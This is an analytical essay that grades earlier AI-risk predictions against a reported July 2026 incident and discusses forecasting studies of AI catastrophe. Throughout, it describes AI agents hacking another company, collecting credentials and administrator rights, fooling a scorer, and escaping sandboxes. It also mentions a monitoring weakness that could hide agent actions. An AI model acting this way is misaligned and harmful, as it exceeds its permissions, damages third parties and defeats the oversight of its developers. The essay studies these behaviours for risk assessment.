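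In July, OpenAI's agents did some of what the early warnings described. They broke into other machines and collected credentials, storage space and administrator rights, although their assigned goal was only to pass a test. But the investigators did not report that the agents copied themselves elsewhere or resisted being switched off. Some agents gave up their own runs to help the group, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive for self-preservation.

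Omohundro's warning came 18 years early, but it was less specific than it looks. He gave no date and made an exception for systems designed with enough care, so a well-behaved system would not have proved him wrong.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author Dario Amodei now runs Anthropic, was about more ordinary accidents. It described five research problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. One example was a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own vision. Reward hacking is the closest match among the early warnings, because OpenAI's agents spent most of their effort on fooling a scorer. Agents organising one another also mattered a great deal in July, but that was not one of the five problems.

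Few researchers in 2016 would have denied that a learning system could exploit a badly designed reward, since they had seen it happen in simple simulations. The paper therefore deserves little more credit than the sceptics for the general idea. It would deserve more if sceptics at the time had denied that reward hacking could lead a system to break into another company.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the paperclip story famous. It also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while it is weak and turns against people only once they can't stop it. In Bostrom's scenario, early systems cause accidents and smarter ones cause fewer, so people conclude that greater intelligence makes AI safer.

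The 2026 tests do not show that trend. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, Astra completed unrequested attacks more often than the older Sol. Bostrom's defenders can answer that these models are still too weak to plan a treacherous turn and that more capable ones would hide their intentions. That may be true, but then today's misbehaviour is not evidence for such a turn. Someone who counts both good and bad behaviour as support for it has a theory that no incident could contradict, which the philosopher Karl Popper considered the mark of a pseudoscience.

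### The expectation of no warning shots

Many early writers on AI risk, including Yudkowsky, expected no serious public failure before a catastrophe. The July attack contradicts this under the broad meaning of "warning shot". The expectation probably failed in part because AI models have uneven abilities, so a model can be good enough at hacking to break out but not good enough at planning to stay hidden.

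In a 2017 essay about fire alarms, Yudkowsky argued that no single event would make everyone agree it was time to act on advanced AI. Zvi's *AI #181* calls the July attack and its aftermath "our clearest fire alarm yet", but people disagreed so much about what the attack meant that Yudkowsky's claim has held up fairly well.

The failed expectation that AI would become dangerous suddenly affects estimates of the risk as well as the warners' reputations. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to become dangerous suddenly or gradually. They put the risk of catastrophe at 50% in the sudden case and 10% in the gradual case, because people could learn from earlier failures, so their overall estimate is 30%. Then a serious but survivable incident happens, which they consider four times as likely in the gradual case. They should now raise their probability of the gradual case to 80% and lower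 their overall estimate to 18%.

The July attack counts against the prediction of people who expected no warning shots. It may still raise their estimate of catastrophic risk for other reasons, such as what it reveals about training.

### AI 2027 and its grades

The AI Futures Project, a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario is much easier to check than the older warnings because it describes AI progress in dated stages, with numbers. Alexander helped write it, so he is partly judging his own work when he argues that the July attack fits the scenario.

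In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says that vague statements are more likely to be true but detailed ones give people something definite to examine. Ten independent details with an 80% chance each would all come true only about 11% of the time, so it makes more sense to grade the details separately than to ask whether the whole story happened. Lifland also says that the scenario's overall timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing it. The two called themselves "highly uncertain" when they announced it, so a missed date counts less against them than it would against someone who had claimed to be sure.

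In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote a post about how AI would develop up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. The exceptions included American limits on chip exports to China and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy, both of which came about two years earlier than he predicted. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. The newsletter Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author as admitting that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

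AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that the numerical measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. Some of the results were:

| Prediction for 2025 | Result, as the project graded it |
|---|---|
| The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
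| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year | About $20 billion, at OpenAI |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of the others | The top American companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| Training in coding and web browsing also makes a model a good hacker | Very strong at helping people hack, but its ability to hack alone was unclear |
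| Incidents in real use are no longer as extreme as in 2023–2024 | Possibly wrong |

The July attack resolved only the doubt about hacking. *AI 2027* had also given a reason to expect such behaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten, it argued that training agents to succeed at tasks would bring back the unintended goals that chatbots had seemed to lack. Of the warnings, this one does best on the four tests because it appeared 15 months before the attack, specified a cause, and contradicted what many critics believed, and OpenAI's later account of its training supports much of it.

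The last prediction in the table may have been wrong. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The project considers this a potential counterexample but is unsure how much it counts, since users had prompted some of the behaviour. The authors also expected serious trouble to come later and in secret. In their story, the public learns about a dangerously misaligned model from a leak in October 2027, and no developer's agents attack another company in 2026.

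The project graded its own predictions, but it does not seem to have been lenient. Averaging all the numerical predictions equally would have given a pace of 75%, but the authors preferred the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less important. The length of coding task that AI could complete was hard to grade because the published graph contained an error. It had grown at 1.04 times the pace in the authors' model but only 0.66 times the pace in the graph.

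Some of the correct predictions were also easy to make. The scenario's predictions for mid-2025 were only a few months ahead, and the project concedes that its description of how companies train models was already true when it published the scenario. By August 2026, with more than four months of the year left, Zvi thought the predictions for 2026 had mostly come true.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another well-known forecast, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The clearly wrong prediction was that freely downloadable models would fade. Hugging Face used such a model to analyse the July attack. The scorecard also states in advance what evidence would change each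 verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the grades later.

### Yudkowsky and Soares

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, argues that training gives AI systems drives that nobody chose, and that an AI system much smarter than people, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares were confident about the outcome but declined to say when or exactly how it would happen.

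The July attack fits the first claim, but the claim was no longer very bold in 2025. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported that when the target in a hacking test was broken, its model o1 found a way into the system running the test and used it to get the answer. A warning made after such reports deserves less credit than one made in 2008.

The book also includes a story about a fictional model called Sable, which begins to work against its makers during a long run on mathematics problems. The Effective Altruism Forum writer had found a similar scenario absurd before the attack. Sable only partly resembles the July agents, because it has plans that go far beyond its assigned problems, whereas they were mostly trying to get a better score on theirs.

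Soares thought that the OpenAI models in a sense knew their makers did not intend the attack and simply did not care, according to Dagens PS's *"AI-attack väckarklocka" säger Hugging Face-grundaren*. The transcripts published a month later support his claim that the models knew, since agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. But a few agents refused to take part and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, so his claim that the models did not care is too sweeping.

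No incident that people survive can confirm the book's second claim. The July attack makes that claim somewhat more plausible by supporting one of its premises, but the agents were far from superhuman and people regained control of them.

### The sceptics' record

The language-model agents of 2026 spent days looking for ways to fool a scorer. Whatever was going on inside them, they behaved as if they had a goal. The claim that language models have no goals fairly described the chatbots of 2023, which mostly imitated people, but it did not fit these agents.

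The narrower claim that AI systems have not formed lasting goals of their own survives. Marcus made a similar point about the July attack. But someone who held the broad claim in 2023 cannot switch to the narrow one now and count it as a successful prediction, because they would be fitting the claim to events that had already happened. Marcus also expected more incidents of the same type, and two months later an OpenAI agent got round its internet restrictions. His prediction was an easy one by then, but it shows that a person can doubt that AI systems have their own goals and still expect them to cause trouble.

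In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI would take decades to transform society and that people could control it without dramatic new measures. They doubted the paperclip story because companies try out systems on less important tasks first, and a system that took its instructions too literally would fail these early trials.

The July attack partly fits that argument. OpenAI saw the behaviour in a test, mostly in a prototype that it never meant to release. But the test harmed another company, and Sol, which was also involved, was already on the market, so trials had not filtered out the behaviour before release. The essay's claim about decades of slow change is about economics, and incidents barely affect it. Narayanan and Kapoor have also argued that nobody can estimate the probability of AI catastrophe well enough to guide policy, so there is no probability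 estimate to score.

Other sceptics have made predictions with a deadline. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a response to *AI 2027*, predicts that "nothing particularly scary happens" by the end of 2027, apart from the hype-driven kind of scariness that already existed. Many people would say the July attack has already proved this wrong. The post's author could reply that the fear was hype, and the prediction gives no way to decide who is right. The post also predicts that AI will still not be improving itself in a meaningful way, a prediction with the same weakness.

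People who expect rapid progress can be just as vague. Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this as mostly false, but adds that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. Marcus's prediction that no single system would solve more than four tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025 is much clearer.

Higgins is right that people drew conclusions about the July attack before they had the facts, and both companies later revised their accounts. But he is wrong to suggest that the agents weren't cheating or hacking, on the grounds that they were following a logical path and OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. Using other people's credentials to get into another company's servers is hacking, even if it was logical and OpenAI made it too easy.

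### False alarms

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable news stories. The company held back the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Many researchers mocked the decision. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI described its 2019 decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as an experiment and did not predict a disaster. Critics still cite GPT-2 as proof that warnings about AI are overblown, but if OpenAI thought there was a 5% chance of serious harm, it would have expected the release to be harmless. Its concern about impersonation was more premature than wrong. Seven years later, a Chinese company was using Claude to play thousands of invented people on dating apps.

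Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* defends warnings of this kind with the example of an experimental drug. A doctor warns that 100 mg might not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor gives the same warning at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient is fine each time. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander thought opponents of SB 1047, a proposed California law on AI safety, made the same mistake when they pointed out that people had worried about each larger size of model and nothing had happened.

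People who warn of a disaster that doesn't happen should lose more trust the more likely they said it was. Suppose someone warns that each new step has a 2% chance of disaster, and you think this is as likely to be true as there being no chance at all. After three safe steps, the probability that the warning was right falls only from 50% to 48.5%. If they had said 98%, a single safe step would cut it from 50% to about 2%.

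If you lose trust in someone who warned of a risk, your estimate should return to what it would have been without the warning, but no lower. Alexander compares this to a pundit who keeps predicting the imminent death of an elderly dictator. When the pundit is wrong, you should go back to the normal death rate for someone of that age, which is still high and rises every year.

But safe steps can be evidence about the risk itself. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI never takes over, and a 5% chance of takeover at each of the next ten levels of ability. After three levels pass safely, the overall chance of takeover falls from 50% to 41%, but the chance at the next level rises from 5% to 5.9% because fewer levels remain. Someone with these estimates should be less worried overall but slightly more careful with the next model.

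Alexander's argument is strongest for dangers that are bound to arrive eventually. Every drug is toxic at some dose, and he thinks it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists. Events have since supported him on hacking. He contrasts these cases with a person who predicts at every election that the Republicans will end democracy. That outcome is not inevitable and does not become more likely with each election, so the person deserves less attention after each failed prediction.

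Much of the disagreement about AI takeover is about whether more capable AI must eventually escape human control unless somebody solves alignment first. If it must, past false alarms should count little against the people who raised them. Otherwise, repeated and confident false alarms should count heavily against them.

### Confirmed and untested claims

The incidents confirm that capable AI agents will break rules to succeed at a task, sometimes while recognising that they are breaking them. Models from both OpenAI and Anthropic have taken harmful actions that nobody requested, so the behaviour is not limited to one company. Marius Hobbhahn, founder of the AI safety company Apollo Research, concluded more broadly in Dagens PS that society does not yet know how to build such agents safely. The incidents support his conclusion for the methods companies were using in 2026, but they do not show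 that the problem is too hard to solve.

No incident has yet confirmed that AI systems hold lasting aims or could take over. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Good behaviour is some evidence for the claim, but a model hiding its aims would also behave well.

Astral Codex Ten asks whether the July model would have resisted if OpenAI had tried to turn it off before it could get a good score. Resistance would have confirmed part of Omohundro's warning, but would not by itself have settled whether the early warnings were vindicated, because the model might still have cared about nothing beyond the test.

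One of the State of AI Report's predictions for 2027 is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading company's closed model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run a copy. If criminals directed the theft, it would be evidence about misuse but would reveal little about AI systems' goals.

The other is that an agent already in use will copy itself outside its environment and keep operating after someone shuts down the original. This is the part of Omohundro's chess robot example that nobody has yet seen in a real incident. If this happened, investigators would still need to find out whether a person had told the agent to copy itself, and what the copy did after the original task ended.

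## What forecasters said would change their minds, and what did

Forecasters who name in advance the events that would change their estimates can't easily decide after an incident that it supports whatever they already thought. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran such an exercise with 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes it.

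Eleven of the participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the exercise and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum and held video calls in pairs, where each had to summarise the other's view. The two groups disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

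The sceptics and the concerned participants hardly persuaded each other. The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but the news had more to do with this than the sceptics' arguments did. Three of the six explained that governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, and one of them went from 60% to 30%.

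### How much a crux is worth

Participants and researchers thought of about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants gave the probability of each event and their probability of existential catastrophe if the event happened. From these, the researchers calculated each person's implied probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

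An event that would terrify everyone is a poor crux if nobody expects it to happen. The researchers therefore ranked questions by their value of information, which measures how much the answer would reduce a person's uncertainty on average. For a claim with probability p, using base-10 logarithms:

uncertainty = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p)

value of information = uncertainty now − average uncertainty after the answer

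Uncertainty is zero when a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0% or 100%, and highest at 50%. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who thinks there is a 20% chance of existential catastrophe. She also thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

| Alice's situation | Her forecast of catastrophe | Her uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
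| Now | 20% | 0.2173 |
| AI shows these abilities (35% likely) | 28% | 0.2575 |
| AI does not show them (65% likely) | 15.7% | 0.1888 |

Her average uncertainty afterwards is 35% × 0.2575 + 65% × 0.1888, or 0.2128. The value of information is the reduction from 0.2173, about 0.0045. Knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove the whole 0.2173, so resolving the crux would remove, on average, about 2% of her uncertainty.

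That is about as good as the questions that ranked highest for the concerned group. The median value of each person's own best question was about 5% of an oracle's for the concerned group and 10% for the sceptics.

Several popular topics had no value as evidence for the median person in either group. These included fast American economic growth, compulsory testing of AI systems, and published demonstrations that AI models pursue subgoals such as self-preservation. A question about cyberattacks had no value for the median sceptic and almost none for the median concerned participant. Anyone from either group who now finds the July attack decisive should therefore be able to identify something important in it besides hacking, or admit that they undervalued hacking as evidence in 2023.

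Each group's most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. The sceptics wanted to know whether the median superforecaster from an earlier tournament would put extinction from AI at 5% or more by 2030. The concerned group wanted to know whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Deferring to people you trust is reasonable, but it makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. If ten superforecasters raise their estimates because of the July attack, an eleventh who has already accounted for the attack should not raise theirs again because the ten did.

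### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

The question that did most to bring the groups together was about METR, then called ARC Evals. It asked whether METR, "or a project with similar objectives", would conclude by the end of 2030 that state-of-the-art models could "devise effective strategies for autonomous replication", "effectively acquire resources", and "successfully evade being deactivated when operating 'in the wild'".

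Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how the answer would affect the disagreement between every sceptic and every concerned participant, 121 pairs in all. In the pair with the median result, the sceptic had the alias Blake and the concerned participant the alias Yael:

| METR's conclusion by 2030 | Blake's forecast | Yael's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
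| Models have these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| No such conclusion | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that METR would find these abilities, and Yael 31.5%. The researchers combined the two by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The average gap after the answer is then:

22.2% × 30.3 + 77.8% × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The answer should therefore close about one point of the 22.7, or just under 5%. (The published figure of 5.35% uses a logarithmic measure of disagreement.)

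Blake's and Yael's forecasts would move closer only if METR did not find the abilities. A positive finding would raise Yael's forecast by almost eight points and Blake's by 0.02 points, so they would disagree more. For this pair, the expected agreement comes from Yael becoming less worried after several uneventful years, whereas many people expect an alarming incident to bring sceptics and worriers together.

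The effect was small partly because 2030 is a long way from 2100. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance of at least one of a set of very bad outcomes from AI and the sceptics giving 30%. Much of their disagreement is about when the danger comes, and events before 2030 can provide little evidence about later decades.

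The two groups also trusted different kinds of argument. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute adds that a single decisive question probably doesn't exist when people disagree this much, because if it did, they would already disagree less.

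### Whether 2026 met the conditions

The exercise also included a question on "escalating warning shots", which required deaths. It asked about "two separate events in which AIs kill large, increasing numbers of people" by 2030. These were the median forecasts on this question and the one about METR, after participants had spent about an hour on each:

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of the event | Existential catastrophe if it happens | If it does not |
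|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds the three abilities | Sceptics | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| METR finds the three abilities | Concerned | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |
| Escalating warning shots | Sceptics | 0.25% | 1.3% | 0.10% |
| Escalating warning shots | Concerned | 5% | 17% | 23.4% |

Each figure is a separate median, so the numbers in a row may come from different people.

If AI killed large numbers of people twice, the sceptics' forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. That is a small change in percentage points, but it implies a likelihood ratio of about 13, which would take someone who started at 10% to 59%. The sceptics therefore treated the deaths as strong evidence, and their forecast stayed low only because it had started so low.

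The outcome being forecast matters too. Many sceptics thought killing every human is extremely hard and that society would respond to early disasters. The median sceptic put the chance of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years at 1%, ten times the figure for existential catastrophe. Two mass killings by AI might well raise sceptics' forecasts of a third mass killing by far more than their forecasts of extinction, but the crux questions covered only existential catastrophe.

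The exact numbers deserve little weight, because with eleven people in a group, a few changes of mind can move the median a long way. In an earlier ten-minute version of the exercise, the median sceptic's forecast after escalating warning shots was 0.32%, only a threefold rise. The concerned group's median after such events was 37% in the quick version, well above their usual estimate, but 17% in the longer one, well below it. Either reaction makes sense, since a disaster shows that AI is dangerous but may also frighten governments into acting.

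No 2026 incident comes close to escalating warning shots, because nobody is known to have died in any of them. OpenAI's agents came closer to what the METR question describes, because they acquired resources, but the outside investigators did not report that the agents copied themselves elsewhere or avoided being shut down.

The question also requires a qualified group to draw the conclusion. METR staff helped investigate the July attack, but they studied how the agents behaved and did not certify the three abilities. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly, concluded more generally in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping this attack is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against treating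 uncertainty about one as evidence of safety.

The deadline is still four years away, however, and the attack may have made a positive answer more likely. Suppose it raises the median sceptic's probability of such a finding from 1% to 20%. Based on the forecasts in the table, their estimate of existential catastrophe should then rise from about 0.11% to 0.28%. If a concerned participant goes from 25% to 60% on the same question, their estimate rises only from 23.3% to 24.1%. Both calculations assume that the attack affects these estimates only by changing the probability of a positive finding from METR.

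Forecasters in 2023 also considered an event that is more likely to have happened, in which developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems that had cost at least $10 million, after it showed "power-seeking behavior". In July OpenAI shut down an internal deployment of a model that had escaped its sandbox. Whether this qualifies depends on whether an escape counts as seeking power and whether ending one deployment counts as disabling the system. If it qualifies, the 2023 forecasts imply a median risk of 0.20% for sceptics and 30% for the concerned group, compared with 0.12% and 17.8% if no such event happens.

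Participants considered these questions one at a time, and nobody asked how they would respond to several of these events together, which could change their forecasts much more. If METR found the three abilities and AI also killed large numbers of people twice, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to about 12%, provided the METR finding and the deaths were independent evidence. They would not be independent, because an AI system that kills on that scale probably has some of the abilities METR looks for.

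The institute designed its conditional trees project for such combinations. An expert names an early event that would change their estimate, then says what would matter next if it happened, and what would if it did not. The result is a branching set of questions with a forecast for each path. Only four to six experts answered each question, so one unusual answer could distort a branch. The forecasts are therefore more useful for deciding what to watch than for estimating the risk.

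### Forecasts before and after the July attack

The institute's survey on major risks ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, as one wave of a regular panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's 339 experts and reports that most of their forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders predict. When the survey ran, OpenAI's agents had already set up their first message boards, but the public knew nothing about them, so the answers are a useful record of opinion before the attack.

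| Outcome | Median expert forecast |
|---|---|
| One AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% |
| AI catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
| The same by 2050 | 1% if slow, 5% if rapid |
| The same by 2100 | 2% if slow, 10% if rapid |

Superforecasters gave the smaller event a 70% probability, higher than the experts did, while the public gave it 35%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, both experts and superforecasters thought that if such an event happens, there is a one in four chance it will happen by 2031. For the median expert, that implies an overall chance of roughly 15% that it will happen by then.

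Even assuming rapid progress, these experts put the probability that a tenth of humanity would die by 2100 at half what the concerned group had given in 2023 for existential catastrophe, a much worse outcome. The institute had picked the concerned group because its members were worried, so the difference is not a sign that experts have become less worried since 2023.

MIT's expert survey, which used a looser definition of catastrophe, also predates the attack. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) dates the survey's three rounds to late 2025. Even assuming that organisations would adopt cost-effective precautions, the experts gave each of five kinds of risk, out of 24, more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030.

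Forecasters were already raising their ratings of AI's importance before July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Panellists rated how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

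The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. Experts who saw their December forecast nearly come true in May had reason to expect faster progress whatever happened at Hugging Face. Anyone comparing 2025 with late 2026 would therefore attribute to the attack some changes that were already under way.

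To isolate the attack's effect, the same panellists would need to answer the June questions again. The survey's next wave covered other topics, which the institute reports in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Even repeating the questions might not reveal much. Judging by the 2023 forecasts, even a sceptic who took the attack seriously might move by only a fraction of a percentage point, and a change in who answers the survey could easily hide a shift that small.

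Reports about individuals are easier to find, but it is harder to draw conclusions from them. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) writes that the leader of one AI laboratory told a conference in Berkeley that the attack had substantially increased his concern about laboratories losing control. His change of view is notable because he presumably already knew a great deal about AI agents. But Pariser doesn't name him or give figures for his concern before or after the attack, and people at an AI conference are a poor sample even of expert opinion. Like Altman's reaction and the Forum writer's, Pariser's account shows that some people changed their minds, but not how common this was.

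### Whether a good short-term record earns trust

The tournament the sceptics cared about was the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, and its median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Since then, 38 of its shorter-term questions, on AI and other risks, have been answered. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall.

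A tie gives no reason to trust either group more on extinction. Someone who weighted them equally beforehand should keep their estimate of about 1.7%. Both groups could be too cautious about AI in particular. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The experts came closer, which is a small reason to trust them more on the speed of AI progress, and a weaker reason to trust them more on whether fast progress leads to extinction.

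The case for trusting forecasters with a good record is that forecasting is a general skill. People who weigh evidence well and admit what they don't know should do better on hard questions as well as easy ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms, in which the forecasts generally matched how often events happened. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research in which experts beat simple extrapolation from base rates over 25 years, at least on some types of question.

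The 2023 groups also made different predictions about the next few years, so one group could soon have a better record than the other. An observer who trusts the median sceptic and the median concerned participant equally would put the probability of existential catastrophe at about 12%. The concerned participant thought METR was 25 times as likely to find the three abilities as the sceptic did. If METR finds them, the observer should raise the weight they give the concerned view from 50% to 96%, which doubles their estimate of catastrophe to 24%. If METR has not found them by the deadline, the estimate falls to about 10%. An undecided observer can therefore learn far more from this crux than a concerned participant would, provided that being right about METR's findings is a sign of being right about 2100.

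The case is weakest on that condition. The same research found that experts were much less accurate over 25 years than over two. In one large comparison of superforecasters with other forecasters, the average question was open for 214 days. The study of a million questions covered forecasts from hours to years ahead and still found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas.

Small probabilities are also very hard to score. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent disasters a 1% chance, another gives each 0.1%, and none of them happens. It would take about 254 such questions for the results to favour the second forecaster by ten to one, and no forecaster will ever have that many on human extinction.

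Cruxes also require conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Making them may be a separate skill. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander writes that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the institute had found that such systems did much worse on conditional ones. People may not share this weakness, but the finding is a reason to test them before assuming that good forecasters also know what would change their minds.

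### The objection that the numbers are too unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but extinction by AI has no similar cases to count and no comparable theory. That leaves personal judgement, and they think putting a number on it makes a guess look like a measurement. They prefer policies that do some good whether the risk is large or negligible.

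The 2023 exercise gives them plenty of support. After eight weeks of discussion, the participants' final forecasts ranged from 0.0001% to 55%, a factor of 550,000. Survey wording can also mislead experts. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report *Introducing LEAP* after readers noticed an error in how it had presented a question that asked panellists to predict the panel's own later judgement.

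But governments have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, even without a stated probability. They may also be able to act on a wide range of estimates. One of the 2023 sceptics saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold" of being too high. The objection is therefore strongest against policies that would make sense at 5% but not at 1%, and weaker against cheap precautions such as monitoring agents during tests.

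It also applies less to forecasts that events will soon confirm or refute. Narayanan himself co-wrote the paper on the institute's expert panel, and many of the panel's questions are about measurable developments over the next few years. He can support those forecasts and reject a probability of extinction by 2100 without contradicting himself, because only the short-term forecasts will build up a record that anyone can check.

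## What the response to an incident reveals about the risk

Nearly every forecast of AI catastrophe contains a guess about how people will react to danger, even if the forecaster never writes it down. In the three-step argument applied earlier to the July attack, the guess is in the last step, which is about whether people stop misbehaving agents in time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. What developers and governments do after an incident is therefore evidence about the risk, and it can matter more than the incident itself.

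### How a worrying incident can lower an estimate

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that future agents will try to escape human control. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If they try, the chance of catastrophe is 50% without an effective response and 10% with one. The person thinks an effective response is 75% likely if a serious incident gives people warning, and 25% likely if none does. If the danger is real, they consider a warning as likely as not, which makes the overall chance of an effective response 50%. Their estimate of catastrophe is:

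40% × (50% × 50% + 50% × 10%) = 12%

Then a serious incident happens, and people react to it strongly or weakly:

| Stage | Chance that agents will try to escape | Chance of an effective response if they do | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the incident | 40% | 50% | 12% |
| After the incident, before any reaction | 60% | 75% | 12% |
| After a strong reaction | 60% | 90% | 8.4% |
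| After a weak reaction | 60% | 40% | 20.4% |

The incident alone leaves the estimate at 12%, because the bad news about agents and the better chance of a response cancel out. If the reaction is then strong, the estimate falls below 12%, even though the person is now much more worried about the agents themselves. A weak reaction nearly doubles the estimate.

A forecaster should compare the reaction to a serious incident with the reaction they expected. A short pause in training can reasonably reassure someone who expected companies to do nothing, but it should disappoint someone who expected new laws by December.

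### Pauses in training

Altman said in late July that OpenAI had paused training because of the attack, but he did not make clear how many models this covered. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and was moving resources towards safety. OpenAI stopped training again, for 11 days, after the September incident, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

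During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. The agents escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet by exploiting unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The company says it made the necessary repairs before it resumed training on 1 October. That OpenAI looked for ways out and closed them is some of the best evidence that its response was better than expected, though the exercise also showed how many were still open two months after the attack.

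Outsiders have not confirmed all the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

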